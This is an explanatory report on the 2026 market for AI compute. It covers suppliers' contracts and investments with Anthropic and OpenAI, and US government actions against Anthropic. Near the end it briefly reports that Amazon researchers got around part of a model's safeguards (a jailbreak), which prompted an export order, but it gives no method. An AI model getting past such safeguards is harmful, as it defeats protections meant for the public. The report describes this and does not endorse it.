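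Suppose a unit of compute earns a developer $5 and costs it $2. If the developer has nowhere else to go, the supplier can raise the price to almost $5. If the developer can move to another supplier's chips for $2, plus $0.50 to adapt its software, the current supplier can charge no more than about $2.50. The ability to switch, called the developer's outside option, can be worth a lot even if the developer never switches.

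However, the other supplier must have chips available. If it has room for only a quarter of the developer's work, the current supplier can still charge almost $5 for the remaining three quarters. Anthropic's ability to move work between suppliers is therefore worth least during a shortage, which is also when holding back computing power costs a supplier least.

Training is also much harder to move to different hardware than inference. For inference, a developer runs many separate copies of a finished model, each on a small group of chips. Once its engineers have adapted the model to a new type of chip, software can send the next request to any copy. In training, thousands of chips work together and exchange results at every step, so engineers tune the software to one type of chip and the network that connects the chips. A training run can last for weeks or months. To move one partway through,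 engineers would have to convert everything the model had learned so far and check that training stayed stable on hardware that handles numbers slightly differently.

This matters because inference for paying customers takes up the smaller part of Anthropic's computing power. Tom's Hardware calculated that at most 27% of the company's spending on compute in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers, while at least 66% went on training, research and its own use of Claude. Some of that internal use is also inference and easy to move, but much of the rest probably isn't easy to move. If it lost one supplier, Anthropic could still move inference off its remaining chips to make room for training.

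Four types of chip don't mean four independent sources, either. Google designed the TPUs that Anthropic leases through Broadcom, so its direct contract with Google and the Broadcom leases together put

$121.3 billion + $161.2 billion = $282.5 billion

into chips designed by a competitor, nearly a third of all its commitments in early November. The leases do make Anthropic less dependent on Google's cloud, because it can install the chips in data centres run by others. This resembles the newspapers in Klein and colleagues' account, which owned their presses because they couldn't afford a delay.

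Anthropic has been looking for other data centre suppliers. It has a $50 billion deal with the smaller cloud firm Fluidstack, and former cryptocurrency miners such as TeraWulf and Hut 8 are building data centres for it, according to The Indian Express. These companies already have land and electricity, so they can often deliver sooner than Amazon or Microsoft, which have long backlogs. Anthropic wanted large sites at first, then began considering sites of 200 megawatts, and later ones as small as 50.

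These deals raise the share of lost supply that others can replace (r in the withdrawal condition), but smaller firms are less certain to deliver. By November 2026 Lambda had missed a deadline for leasing a site, which gave Anthropic the right to cancel $34.9 billion of their contract, and Nscale had not yet found the financing for its own contract, according to the analyst Patience. If firms like these fail, Anthropic will depend more on the three clouds than the contract totals suggest.

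### A shortage that affected everyone

By April 2026, demand for AI had outrun the supply of compute almost everywhere. The hourly price of renting one of Nvidia's newest chips rose 48% in two months, from $2.75 to $4.08, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*. OpenAI decided to close its video app Sora, partly to free chips for its coding and business products. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said she was spending much of her time looking for compute. Microsoft's GitHub put new limits on its coding assistant.

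Small customers did worse in some ways. After raising prices by more than 20% in late 2025, CoreWeave began to require smaller customers to sign three-year contracts instead of one-year ones. Fear of these customers' position in AI is not a plausible reason for the change.

Anthropic was hit especially hard. Over the 90 days to 8 April, the service that lets other companies' software use Claude worked 98.95% of the time. That means it was down for about

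0.0105 × 90 × 24 ≈ 23 hours

compared with about 13 minutes at the 99.99% that established cloud companies usually achieve. The problem hadn't gone away by the autumn. In a November survey by the research firm Futurum, 62% of companies using Claude reported that usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, according to Patience. The figures were 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini.

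The gap between Claude and Gemini is what we would expect if Google gave its own models priority. But OpenAI also competes with Microsoft, Google and Amazon while renting compute from all three, and its customers ran into limits much less often than Anthropic's. Competition with the cloud providers therefore can't by itself explain the difference between Anthropic and OpenAI. The survey also measured the limits that developers set for their customers, which depend on how much compute each developer keeps for training.

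Anthropic's own planning explains part of the gap. It usually buys compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so it had ordered much of the capacity for the first half of 2026 between mid-2024 and mid-2025. Its revenue then grew 14-fold in a year, while its spending on compute grew less than fourfold. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been wary of ordering too much. He said in early 2026 that a developer that expects tenfold growth and gets fivefold could go bankrupt, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. A company that orders this cautiously and then grows this quickly would run short of compute even if its suppliers weren't holding any back.

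### Was Anthropic's shortage a provoked withdrawal?

The timing is evidence against the idea that cloud providers held back computing power from Anthropic because it competes with them. Anthropic was short of compute in early 2026, but it had ordered most of the missing compute before it overtook OpenAI in business revenue. The complaints about Claude on Amazon's Bedrock are from April 2025. As Anthropic pulled ahead, its suppliers committed to providing more. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, not counting leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion in June 2026. Between the leaked September draft and the November filing, its minimum commitment to Microsoft rose by 43% and its minimum commitment to Google by 9%.

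These figures are good evidence that the cloud providers wanted Anthropic's business, but they don't measure delivered capacity. A higher minimum also commits Anthropic to more, and a supplier with more bargaining power might have insisted on it. The contracts are therefore compatible with some repricing, which is a mild form of withdrawal. Anthropic also told investors that it pays more per unit for compute it buys at short notice, but any late buyer pays more in a shortage.

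The clouds' behaviour didn't obviously follow the size of Anthropic's lead either. Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so suppliers reacting to its lead should have become more generous then. Anthropic signed about $245 billion of new minimum commitments after June, including leases. But it had taken on roughly twice as much in the first half of the year, when its lead was growing. In those six months, its minimum purchase commitments rose by about $211 billion and its leases that had not yet begun rose by about $271 billion, according to figures in Hindustan Times. The later period was shorter, but nothing suggests that suppliers became more generous as the lead shrank. This is a rough test, because large contracts take months to negotiate and the period is so short.

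Anthropic can only partly be compared with weaker developers. OpenAI and many small customers were also short of compute, but Anthropic may have received a smaller fraction of what it asked for than they did. Nobody has published the figures needed to check this, and the survey of usage limits is a poor substitute.

As for a simpler cause, the general shortage and Anthropic's cautious ordering together account for nearly everything known about the case. Google's conduct in 2023 offers a useful comparison from before Anthropic was a leader. When a cluster of Nvidia chips that Google rented to Anthropic proved unreliable, Google's engineers worked seven days a week for a month to repair it, according to TheWrap's *Google’s AI Business Finds Itself at a Crossroads*. No comparable account from 2026 shows a cloud provider neglecting a fault in order to hurt Anthropic. (Amazon's warning about Anthropic's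 model Fable 5 belongs to the story of the US government's restrictions.)

The public record doesn't show cloud providers withdrawing compute from a developer because it pulled ahead, though a milder response is possible. Google and Microsoft have good reason to reserve some new chips for their own models, and it would be surprising if they never did. But they would probably do this even if Anthropic were far behind, because companies normally supply their own products first. It would be a reaction to Anthropic's lead only if they favoured their own models more as that lead grew.

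### What allocation data would show

The most useful figure would be the share of each developer's orders that a cloud provider met, but a developer that expects rationing may ask for twice what it needs. Offers to sign a take-or-pay contract are a more reliable measure of need, because if the cloud provider accepted, the developer would have to pay for the whole amount whether or not it used it. The comparison should also allow for the date of the offer, the type of chip and the developer's ability to pay.

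| Evidence | General shortage | Restriction aimed at the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Share of firm offers that the cloud accepts | Similar for comparable developers | Lower for the leader |
| Delays in delivery | Similar for comparable developers | Longer for the leader |
| Who gets scarce chips | Usually the highest bidder | Weaker developers, even at a lower price |
| New chips kept for the cloud's own models | Depends on demand for those models | Rises with the leader's lead |

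The third row would be the most convincing, although a cloud provider might also accept a lower price to avoid depending too heavily on Anthropic.

Outsiders can't yet compile even a full list of the contracts. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's November prospectus with its partners' own filings and found 18 relationships, only four of which appeared in both. Akamai, for example, disclosed that Anthropic had committed about $11.6 billion to it, but the prospectus didn't name Akamai. The cloud providers hold the records of offers, prices and delivery dates, and a regulator could demand them, as the FTC did for its study of AI partnerships.

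The SpaceX contract may provide evidence sooner. SpaceX can give notice of termination once the initial periods end in early 2027. If it did so and then rented the same chips to a weaker developer at a noticeably lower price, the shortage would be unlikely to explain the decision.

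## Do chip makers back a dominant customer or build up its rivals?

Chip makers have mostly done both. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Google each have large deals with both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Nvidia also finances many smaller companies. Chip makers have good reason to want many buyers, but the buyers with the most power over Nvidia are the large cloud providers. Much of its support for a leading developer's rivals is therefore probably meant to counter Amazon, Google and Microsoft rather than that developer.

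### Why a chip maker wants many buyers

When chips are scarce, a chip maker earns most if several customers bid against each other. Suppose a chip costs 25 to make and is worth 100 to an AI developer. If two developers want the last batch, the price rises to almost 100, for a profit of about 75 a chip. If one developer has driven the other out of business, the chip maker has to bargain with the survivor. An equal split of the gain gives a price of

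25 + (100 − 25) ÷ 2 = 62.5

and the profit falls by half, to 37.5. The example is made up, but a margin of 75% is realistic. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion* (2026).

Size alone may not get a buyer a discount from a monopolist, as Snyder's evidence showed, so a developer needs some alternative to Nvidia. It can buy from AMD or Google, or it can design its own chip, which makes more sense the more chips it needs. Suppose a design costs $3 billion and saves $20,000 on every chip. It pays for itself after

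$3 billion ÷ $20,000 = 150,000 chips

If six developers need 100,000 chips each, and designing a chip costs $3 billion but saves $20,000 per unit, each would save only $2 billion, so none has reason to design its own. If one developer takes over the whole market and needs 600,000, it saves $12 billion by spending the same $3 billion. The Next Platform's *Only A Few AI Platforms Can Survive* similarly explains why the large cloud companies have their own processors, since only very large buyers need enough chips to justify designing them. Announcing a chip can also help a buyer bargain with its suppliers. The Next Platform dismisses one such project, at Elon Musk's companies, as a tactic for getting cheaper processors.

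A chip maker that feared a dominant customer would be unwise to limit that customer's supply. If Nvidia sold OpenAI far fewer chips than it needed, OpenAI would have more reason to finish its own chip or buy Google's. Nvidia does better to keep selling to its big customers while helping other buyers grow.

### Nvidia's smaller customers

Nvidia's sales have become less concentrated. In the quarter to October 2026 it sold $60.1 billion of data centre products to the largest cloud and internet companies, and $47.5 billion to smaller cloud firms, industrial companies and other businesses. The second group's purchases had nearly tripled in a year, while the first group's had grown by 71%. Working back from those growth rates, the second group's share a year earlier was about

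$16.1 billion ÷ $51.2 billion ≈ 31%

and it had since risen to 44%.

Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told analysts that demand still exceeded supply. Nvidia therefore had to choose who got its chips, but the sales figures don't prove that it favoured small customers. The large cloud companies were meeting some of their needs with their own chips. Nvidia also attributed part of the second group's latest growth to AI developers that had begun building their own data centres, according to IT Masters Mag's *Nvidia Q3 2027*. And sales to the largest companies grew slightly faster than sales to the rest over the latest quarter.

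Nvidia's support for CoreWeave, a smaller cloud firm, is a clearer case. During the 2023 chip shortage, Nvidia reportedly steered chips towards CoreWeave and away from the large clouds. In January 2026 Nvidia bought another $2 billion of CoreWeave's shares. It had already agreed to buy more than $6 billion of CoreWeave's services through 2032. CoreWeave would also be among the first to install Nvidia's coming products, and Nvidia would help it obtain land and power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia invests an additional $2 billion in CoreWeave* (2026). The $2 billion was about 2% of what CoreWeave planned to spend on new infrastructure, so early access to products may have been worth more to CoreWeave than the money.

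Nvidia had $32 billion of agreements with such firms by October 2026. These earn it money from the hardware and a share of the rental income above a guaranteed minimum. Kress said many smaller clouds and AI developers were growing faster than their balance sheets could support. The analyst Daniel Newman, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’*, gave the more strategic reason that Nvidia is creating large clouds that won't try to design competing chips.

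Both reasons are plausible, and neither depends much on which developer has the best model. CoreWeave rents chips to OpenAI, so by helping CoreWeave, Nvidia has increased the compute available to a leading developer.

### The $100 billion plan for OpenAI

Nvidia has also invested in many AI companies that compete with each other, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as well as younger developers such as Thinking Machines and Reflection. Its stakes in private companies rose in value from $22 billion in January 2026 to $65.5 billion in October, and it had joined 105 funding rounds during the year, according to Infobae's *Nvidia casi triplicó desde enero el valor de sus inversiones* (2026).

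The largest of these plans, between Nvidia and OpenAI, later shrank. On 22 September 2025 the two companies announced a letter of intent for OpenAI to install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, paying in stages as each gigawatt was installed, with the first planned for the second half of 2026. That came to $10 billion a gigawatt, much of which OpenAI would in effect spend on Nvidia's chips. But a letter of intent doesn't oblige anyone to pay, and the words "intends" and "up to" weakened the commitment further, as the technology writer Siegler pointed out.

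Nvidia and OpenAI still hadn't signed a contract in December, and Nvidia warned in a filing that there was "no assurance" it would complete the investment (Fortune, 2025). In January, The Wall Street Journal reported that talks had stalled after some people at Nvidia raised concerns (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Halts Plan to Invest $100 Billion in OpenAI, WSJ Says*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then told reporters that the $100 billion "was never a commitment" (Fortune, 2026). In February the two companies dropped the plan, and Nvidia bought about $30 billion of OpenAI's shares instead.

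Nvidia appears to have pulled back from OpenAI, but not because of OpenAI's lead. Google's models had overtaken OpenAI's in the autumn, so OpenAI's lead was shrinking when Nvidia pulled back. *Nvidia's $100 billion OpenAI deal has seemingly vanished* (Edwards, 2026) reports that OpenAI had been looking for alternatives to Nvidia's chips since 2025. Investors also disliked circular deals, in which a supplier funds its customer's purchases. Any of these could explain the smaller investment.

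Nvidia's support returned in another form. In August 2026 it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of the value of OpenAI's leases on a data centre campus in Ohio. If OpenAI became insolvent and defaulted, or otherwise failed to pay, Nvidia would generally make up the difference between a guaranteed value and what the landlord could recover by reletting or selling the building. OpenAI would then have to reimburse Nvidia, according to Avcioglu (2026), in *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee*. On paper, Nvidia's exposure to OpenAI therefore exceeded the original plan:

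$30 billion + $105 billion = $135 billion

The two plans aren't directly comparable, since Nvidia may never have to pay anything under the guarantee.

In return, OpenAI must fill the first 4.25 gigawatts of the campus with Nvidia's equipment, with limited exceptions. OpenAI had announced its own chip two months earlier, so the guarantee protects Nvidia against at least some switching. The campus is also the first that OpenAI has leased directly, which should make it less dependent on the large clouds, according to Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*. Nvidia is therefore strengthening a leading developer against those clouds, which are Nvidia's biggest customers.

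### The $10 billion plan for Anthropic

In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, subject to conditions, as part of a deal in which Anthropic would rent compute from Microsoft running on Nvidia's chips. Two months later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared selling advanced chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", which many people took as a criticism of Nvidia. In March 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company's investments in OpenAI and Anthropic were probably its last, because both were about to go public (Jacobs, *Nvidia says its investments in OpenAI and Anthropic are likely its last*).

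When Anthropic went public in November 2026, Nvidia bought $10 billion of its shares at the offering price of $83, which gave it 0.91% of the company. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, suggest that this purchase fulfilled the 2025 agreement, but say that this is their own inference. Nvidia may also have invested some money earlier, since the data firm PitchBook had already listed Anthropic among the companies Nvidia had backed. Nvidia kept backing Anthropic despite Anthropic's growing lead among business customers and the quarrel over China.

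Six other suppliers bought shares in the same private sale. Google bought another $10 billion, AMD $2.5 billion, Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft $1 billion each, and TSMC $0.5 billion, for a total of $26 billion. These stakes are small and give little control, and the suppliers may partly have wanted a good investment. Still, a company that expected Anthropic to become a threat could easily have stayed out.

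### Open-weight models

Nvidia's own AI models, the open-weight Nemotron family, are a better example of building up alternatives to the leaders. A company that uses Claude or ChatGPT pays the developer, which decides what chips to buy, while a company that downloads Nemotron has to buy or rent chips itself. If thousands of companies do this, Nvidia gets many buyers too small to design their own chips.

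Nvidia also agreed in 2026 to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, for about $13 billion, and expects to complete the purchase in 2027. In September, it helped fund a €3 billion round for the French developer Mistral, three days before news that it might invest $10 billion in Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia may put $10bn into Anthropic's IPO*, noted that the possible investment in Anthropic was larger than Mistral's entire round.

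The leading developers could eventually lose some business because of these steps. But Nvidia would have a similar reason to take them even if ten developers were equally strong, because open-weight models bring in new chip buyers either way. A large lead would add to that reason by concentrating demand among fewer buyers.

### AMD and Broadcom

AMD is a long way behind Nvidia in AI chips, so it has had to offer large customers more. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to use 6 gigawatts of its chips. In return AMD granted OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price. OpenAI could buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each. It would earn the right in stages by installing the chips, and AMD's share price also had to reach a series of targets, the last of them $600. If OpenAI met every condition, the shares would be worth at least

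160 million × $600 = $96 billion

or $16 billion for each gigawatt. This is a discount from a competing supplier, as Snyder's evidence would predict, though AMD's shareholders pay for it only if the share price rises a great deal.

AMD gave Meta a similar warrant in February 2026. In a deal with Anthropic signed that July, AMD instead committed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as part of an agreement to supply hardware. AMD has helped two leading developers depend less on Nvidia without tying itself to either.

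Broadcom gains when a customer wants its own chip, because it helps companies turn their designs into working processors, as it has long done for Google. In October 2025 it agreed to develop and install 10 gigawatts of OpenAI-designed processors between late 2026 and 2029, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Is Building Its Own AI Chips*. Broadcom also accepts loan notes for part of Anthropic's chip rent. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Anthropic can't draw cash on these notes and that Broadcom adds the interest to the debt. Broadcom could therefore lose a lot if Anthropic fails, and it gains nothing from slowing Anthropic down.

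### Why Google sells chips to its competitors

Google has more reason than Nvidia or AMD to withhold chips from OpenAI and Anthropic, since its Gemini models compete directly with ChatGPT and Claude. It originally kept its TPU chips mostly for itself, but in October 2025 it agreed to supply Anthropic with up to a million of them. Meta uses them too, and by October 2026 OpenAI was planning to buy some, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI plans to buy Google's chips as part of its AI build-out* (2026). The final terms weren't known, and both companies declined to comment.

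Google would achieve little by refusing to sell compute to OpenAI if OpenAI could buy it elsewhere. Suppose OpenAI wants 100 units from Google, and Nvidia and AMD could supply 90 of them if Google refused. Google would lose the profit on 100 units to deprive OpenAI of 10. In a shortage, the other suppliers could replace fewer units, so a refusal would hurt OpenAI more, but Google could also charge more for each unit and so would give up more profit by refusing.

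Google also competes with Nvidia. A developer that adapts its software to TPUs depends less on Nvidia, and selling more TPUs spreads Google's design costs over more chips. Investors want returns on Google's data centre spending. Google's finance chief said that most of the revenue from agreements to sell TPUs would arrive in 2027, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI pledges to buy Google AI chips* (2026).

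Google's stake in Anthropic gives it a further reason not to harm the company. It owned 13.4% after the November share sale, about twice the 6.6% stake in the earlier example, so it would lose about twice as much on its shares if it harmed Anthropic to help Gemini.

Google may have been less generous to OpenAI. When OpenAI first rented TPUs in 2025, Google withheld its most powerful ones, according to a Google Cloud employee cited in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI turns to Google's AI chips to power its products, source says*. OpenAI was widely regarded as the leading AI developer at the time. This matches Rey and Tirole's prediction that a supplier will sell a competitor a limited amount rather than refuse outright. It is also the best candidate for a case where a chip maker pulled back from a developer because of its dominance.

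The case is still weak. It rests on the account of one unnamed employee, and OpenAI wanted the chips to make inference cheaper and may not have needed the newest ones for that. Google may also have preferred Anthropic because it owned part of it. Above all, Google increased its commitments to Anthropic after Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business revenue. If Google were reacting against whichever developer was ahead, it should have become more cautious with Anthropic.

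The reported change from renting to selling also matters because Google can decline to renew a rental when the contract ends, whereas OpenAI would keep any chips it bought. OpenAI would still depend on Google for repairs, software and the next generation of chips.

### TSMC, ASML and the memory makers

Companies further up the supply chain seldom choose between AI developers. TSMC's customers are chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, so it could cut off one developer only if those designers also agreed not to supply that developer.

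Suppliers' capacity goes largely to buyers that commit early. By October 2026, Nvidia had promised its suppliers $390 billion, up from $119 billion six months earlier. It attributed the latest increase mainly to multi-year agreements to buy memory, and it was willing to pay some suppliers in advance to help them expand. A supplier that sells this way can offer every customer similar terms and still sell most of its output to the largest, which may leave little capacity for small chip designers.

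TSMC benefits greatly from staying neutral, because its customers compete with each other and have to show it their unreleased designs. If they suspected it of favouring one of them, they would have more reason to help Samsung or Intel become a real alternative, much as AT&T's customers had reason to buy their equipment elsewhere. TSMC's plants also last far longer than any developer's lead, so depending on one winner would be a large risk.

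ASML followed a similar policy when it needed money to develop EUV machines. In 2012 it sold shares to Intel, TSMC and Samsung, three of its biggest customers, and kept selling machines to all of them. Its investment in Mistral and the stakes that TSMC and Micron took in Anthropic are small compared with the investors' own sales. Samsung and SK hynix signed letters of intent in 2025 to supply memory for OpenAI's data centres, but they have continued to supply Nvidia.

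There is no public case of TSMC, ASML or one of the three big memory makers refusing to supply a leading American developer because of its lead. The closest to a refusal came when Sam Altman reportedly suggested to TSMC that the world needed 36 new chip plants, as part of a $7 trillion plan. According to 2024 news reports, TSMC's executives thought the idea absurd because even a few extra plants would be a big financial risk. Microsoft had much the same worry about building data centres for OpenAI.

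Governments, by contrast, have cut off chips. The United States barred the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and later tightened and partly relaxed the rules. Nvidia opposed the restrictions because they cost it sales. In November 2026 it still left Chinese data centres out of its revenue forecast. Akimitsu argues that states use such controls because antitrust law can't reach the most concentrated parts of the supply chain, which are under foreign or state control. The controls are evidence that states can cut off supply, but they were meant to keep Chinese developers behind, so they aren't evidence that suppliers turn against a leader.

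### Withdrawal, hedging or support

The pattern across the four suppliers is easier to see side by side.

| Supplier | OpenAI | Anthropic | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $30 billion of shares; guarantee of up to $105 billion | $10 billion of shares | Mistral, xAI, CoreWeave and many more |
| AMD | Warrants in return for using 6 gigawatts of chips | Up to $5 billion of share purchases | Warrants for Meta |
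| Broadcom | 10 gigawatts of custom chips | Chip leases, partly on credit; $1 billion of shares | Google's own chips |
| Google | Rented chips; reported plan to sell more | Up to 1 million chips; 13.4% stake | Meta; Oracle's cloud |

Funding a rival is one step in withdrawing support from a dominant customer, and Nvidia has taken it by funding Mistral. But Nvidia gave the leading developers far more, so "hedging" describes its behavior better than "withdrawal". A chip maker that can't tell which developer will be ahead in two years benefits from selling to all of them and owning a small stake in each. So far, this has brought OpenAI and Anthropic more chips, credit and cash.

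The hedging limits how dominant either can become because it keeps their competitors supplied. Nvidia might hedge more if one developer began to buy most of its output, but that hasn't happened, so there is no record of how it would react. Its guarantee already gives it a reason to keep OpenAI in business, since its obligations could last 20 years from the start of each lease, and the first part of the Ohio campus should open in 2028.

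## Why did the US government restrict Anthropic twice in 2026?

The two restrictions had different causes. In March 2026 the Pentagon shut Anthropic out of defence work after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two strongest models, after Amazon reported a weakness in one model's safeguards. Anthropic's lead over other developers explains little about the first restriction but more about the second, because an official said that other developers' models had not reached the level that worried the government.

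### The demand for "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Claude was the first of the most advanced AI models to be approved for classified government networks, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military users had always banned using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

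The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform. The Pentagon insisted on the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic kept its restrictions on autonomous killing and surveillance but gave up most of the others, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated.

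In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon AI contract. At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said many other vendors had never raised such concerns. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

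Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth also announced that no company doing business with the US military could do any business with Anthropic.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military, so Hegseth's ban, taken literally, would have forced them to stop renting compute to Anthropic and reselling Claude. That would have hurt Anthropic far more than losing the Pentagon as a customer. A government can bind every supplier at once, so it doesn't face the problem that keeps individual suppliers from acting alone.

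The formal letters that followed in March were much narrower, covering only Pentagon contracts. Government lawyers later told a court that defence contractors could still use Claude for other work, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Even so, the Pentagon had never applied the supply chain risk label to an American company before.

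### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two separate laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system | Sabotage, maliciously alter, extract data from "or otherwise manipulate" a product |
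| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Early ruling | Suspended the designation, 26 March | Refused to suspend it, 8 April |
| Main ruling | Struck it down, 27 August | Upheld it by 2 to 1, 25 September |

The Pentagon originally argued that Anthropic might tamper with Claude during a military operation. By August the government had accepted that Anthropic could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which the Constitution forbids.

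Lin relied heavily on the government's own conduct. Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security a few days before declaring it a danger. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, the Pentagon's chief negotiator sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Neither action makes much sense if the Pentagon believed Anthropic was a saboteur.

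Interpreting the broader law, the D.C. Circuit majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as "manipulating" the product even if the company has no bad motive, as The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The majority also found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because of Anthropic's views on AI policy.

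Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, which is different from an American company openly building safety limits into its product. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) suggests that, under the majority's reading, a logistics company that refuses to send its staff into a war zone without protection could also become a supply chain risk.

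On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). While the ruling stands, the Pentagon can forbid contractors to use Claude in their work for it. The ruling generally doesn't affect their unrelated commercial use of Claude, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq.

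### Did Anthropic's lead cause the Pentagon dispute?

The Pentagon had a reason to care about Anthropic's position, because Claude had reached classified networks before its competitors and for a while the Pentagon had few alternatives there. In June it announced that it would no longer be "single-threaded to one AI provider", which suggests it had come to see this dependence as a problem.

The Pentagon made its demand in autumn 2025, months before Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue from business customers. The timing fits a reaction to Anthropic's lead only on the narrow measure of which models could be used for secret work, where Anthropic was already ahead. A defence ministry would care more about that than about business revenue.

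Hegseth's January instruction applied to all the other developers too. OpenAI, one of the strongest developers in the world, announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. The Pentagon therefore seems not to have objected to a powerful supplier, as long as the supplier accepted its terms.

The government also did not pull further away as Anthropic improved. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. Senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on it, and Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA were starting to use it. Parts of the government were moving towards the leading developer to get its best model, which political scientists call bandwagoning.

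The exclusion may also have a simpler cause. The D.C. Circuit attributed it to a refused contract term, and Lin attributed it to public criticism. These explanations contradict each other, but either would apply equally to a developer with a mediocre model.

Anthropic's strength may still have made the quarrel fiercer. If Claude had been easy to replace, the Pentagon could have let the agreement run out. It would have had no reason to threaten to take Claude by force of law, or to complain that Anthropic wanted a "veto" over military operations, because Anthropic would have had no power to block them. The case is a poor example of a provoked withdrawal, but it shows that a customer may react more harshly to a supplier's conditions when it depends on that supplier.

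### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Fable 5 strong safeguards and sold it to the general public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic let only approved organisations use it, to defend their own systems.

Researchers at Amazon soon found a way around part of Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the finding to White House officials and then to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies, which it does not name, also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

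At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get the government's permission before giving any foreign national access to either model. US export rules can treat access by a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order covered immigrants and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. By 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone, while its older models stayed available. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), the government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model that the public was already using.

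The White House and Anthropic disagree about what happened in the hours before the letter. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes and offered no details of the threat. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that Amodei "refused" to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that officials then "reluctantly" issued the order, according to Business Standard's *Amazon likely voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown*.

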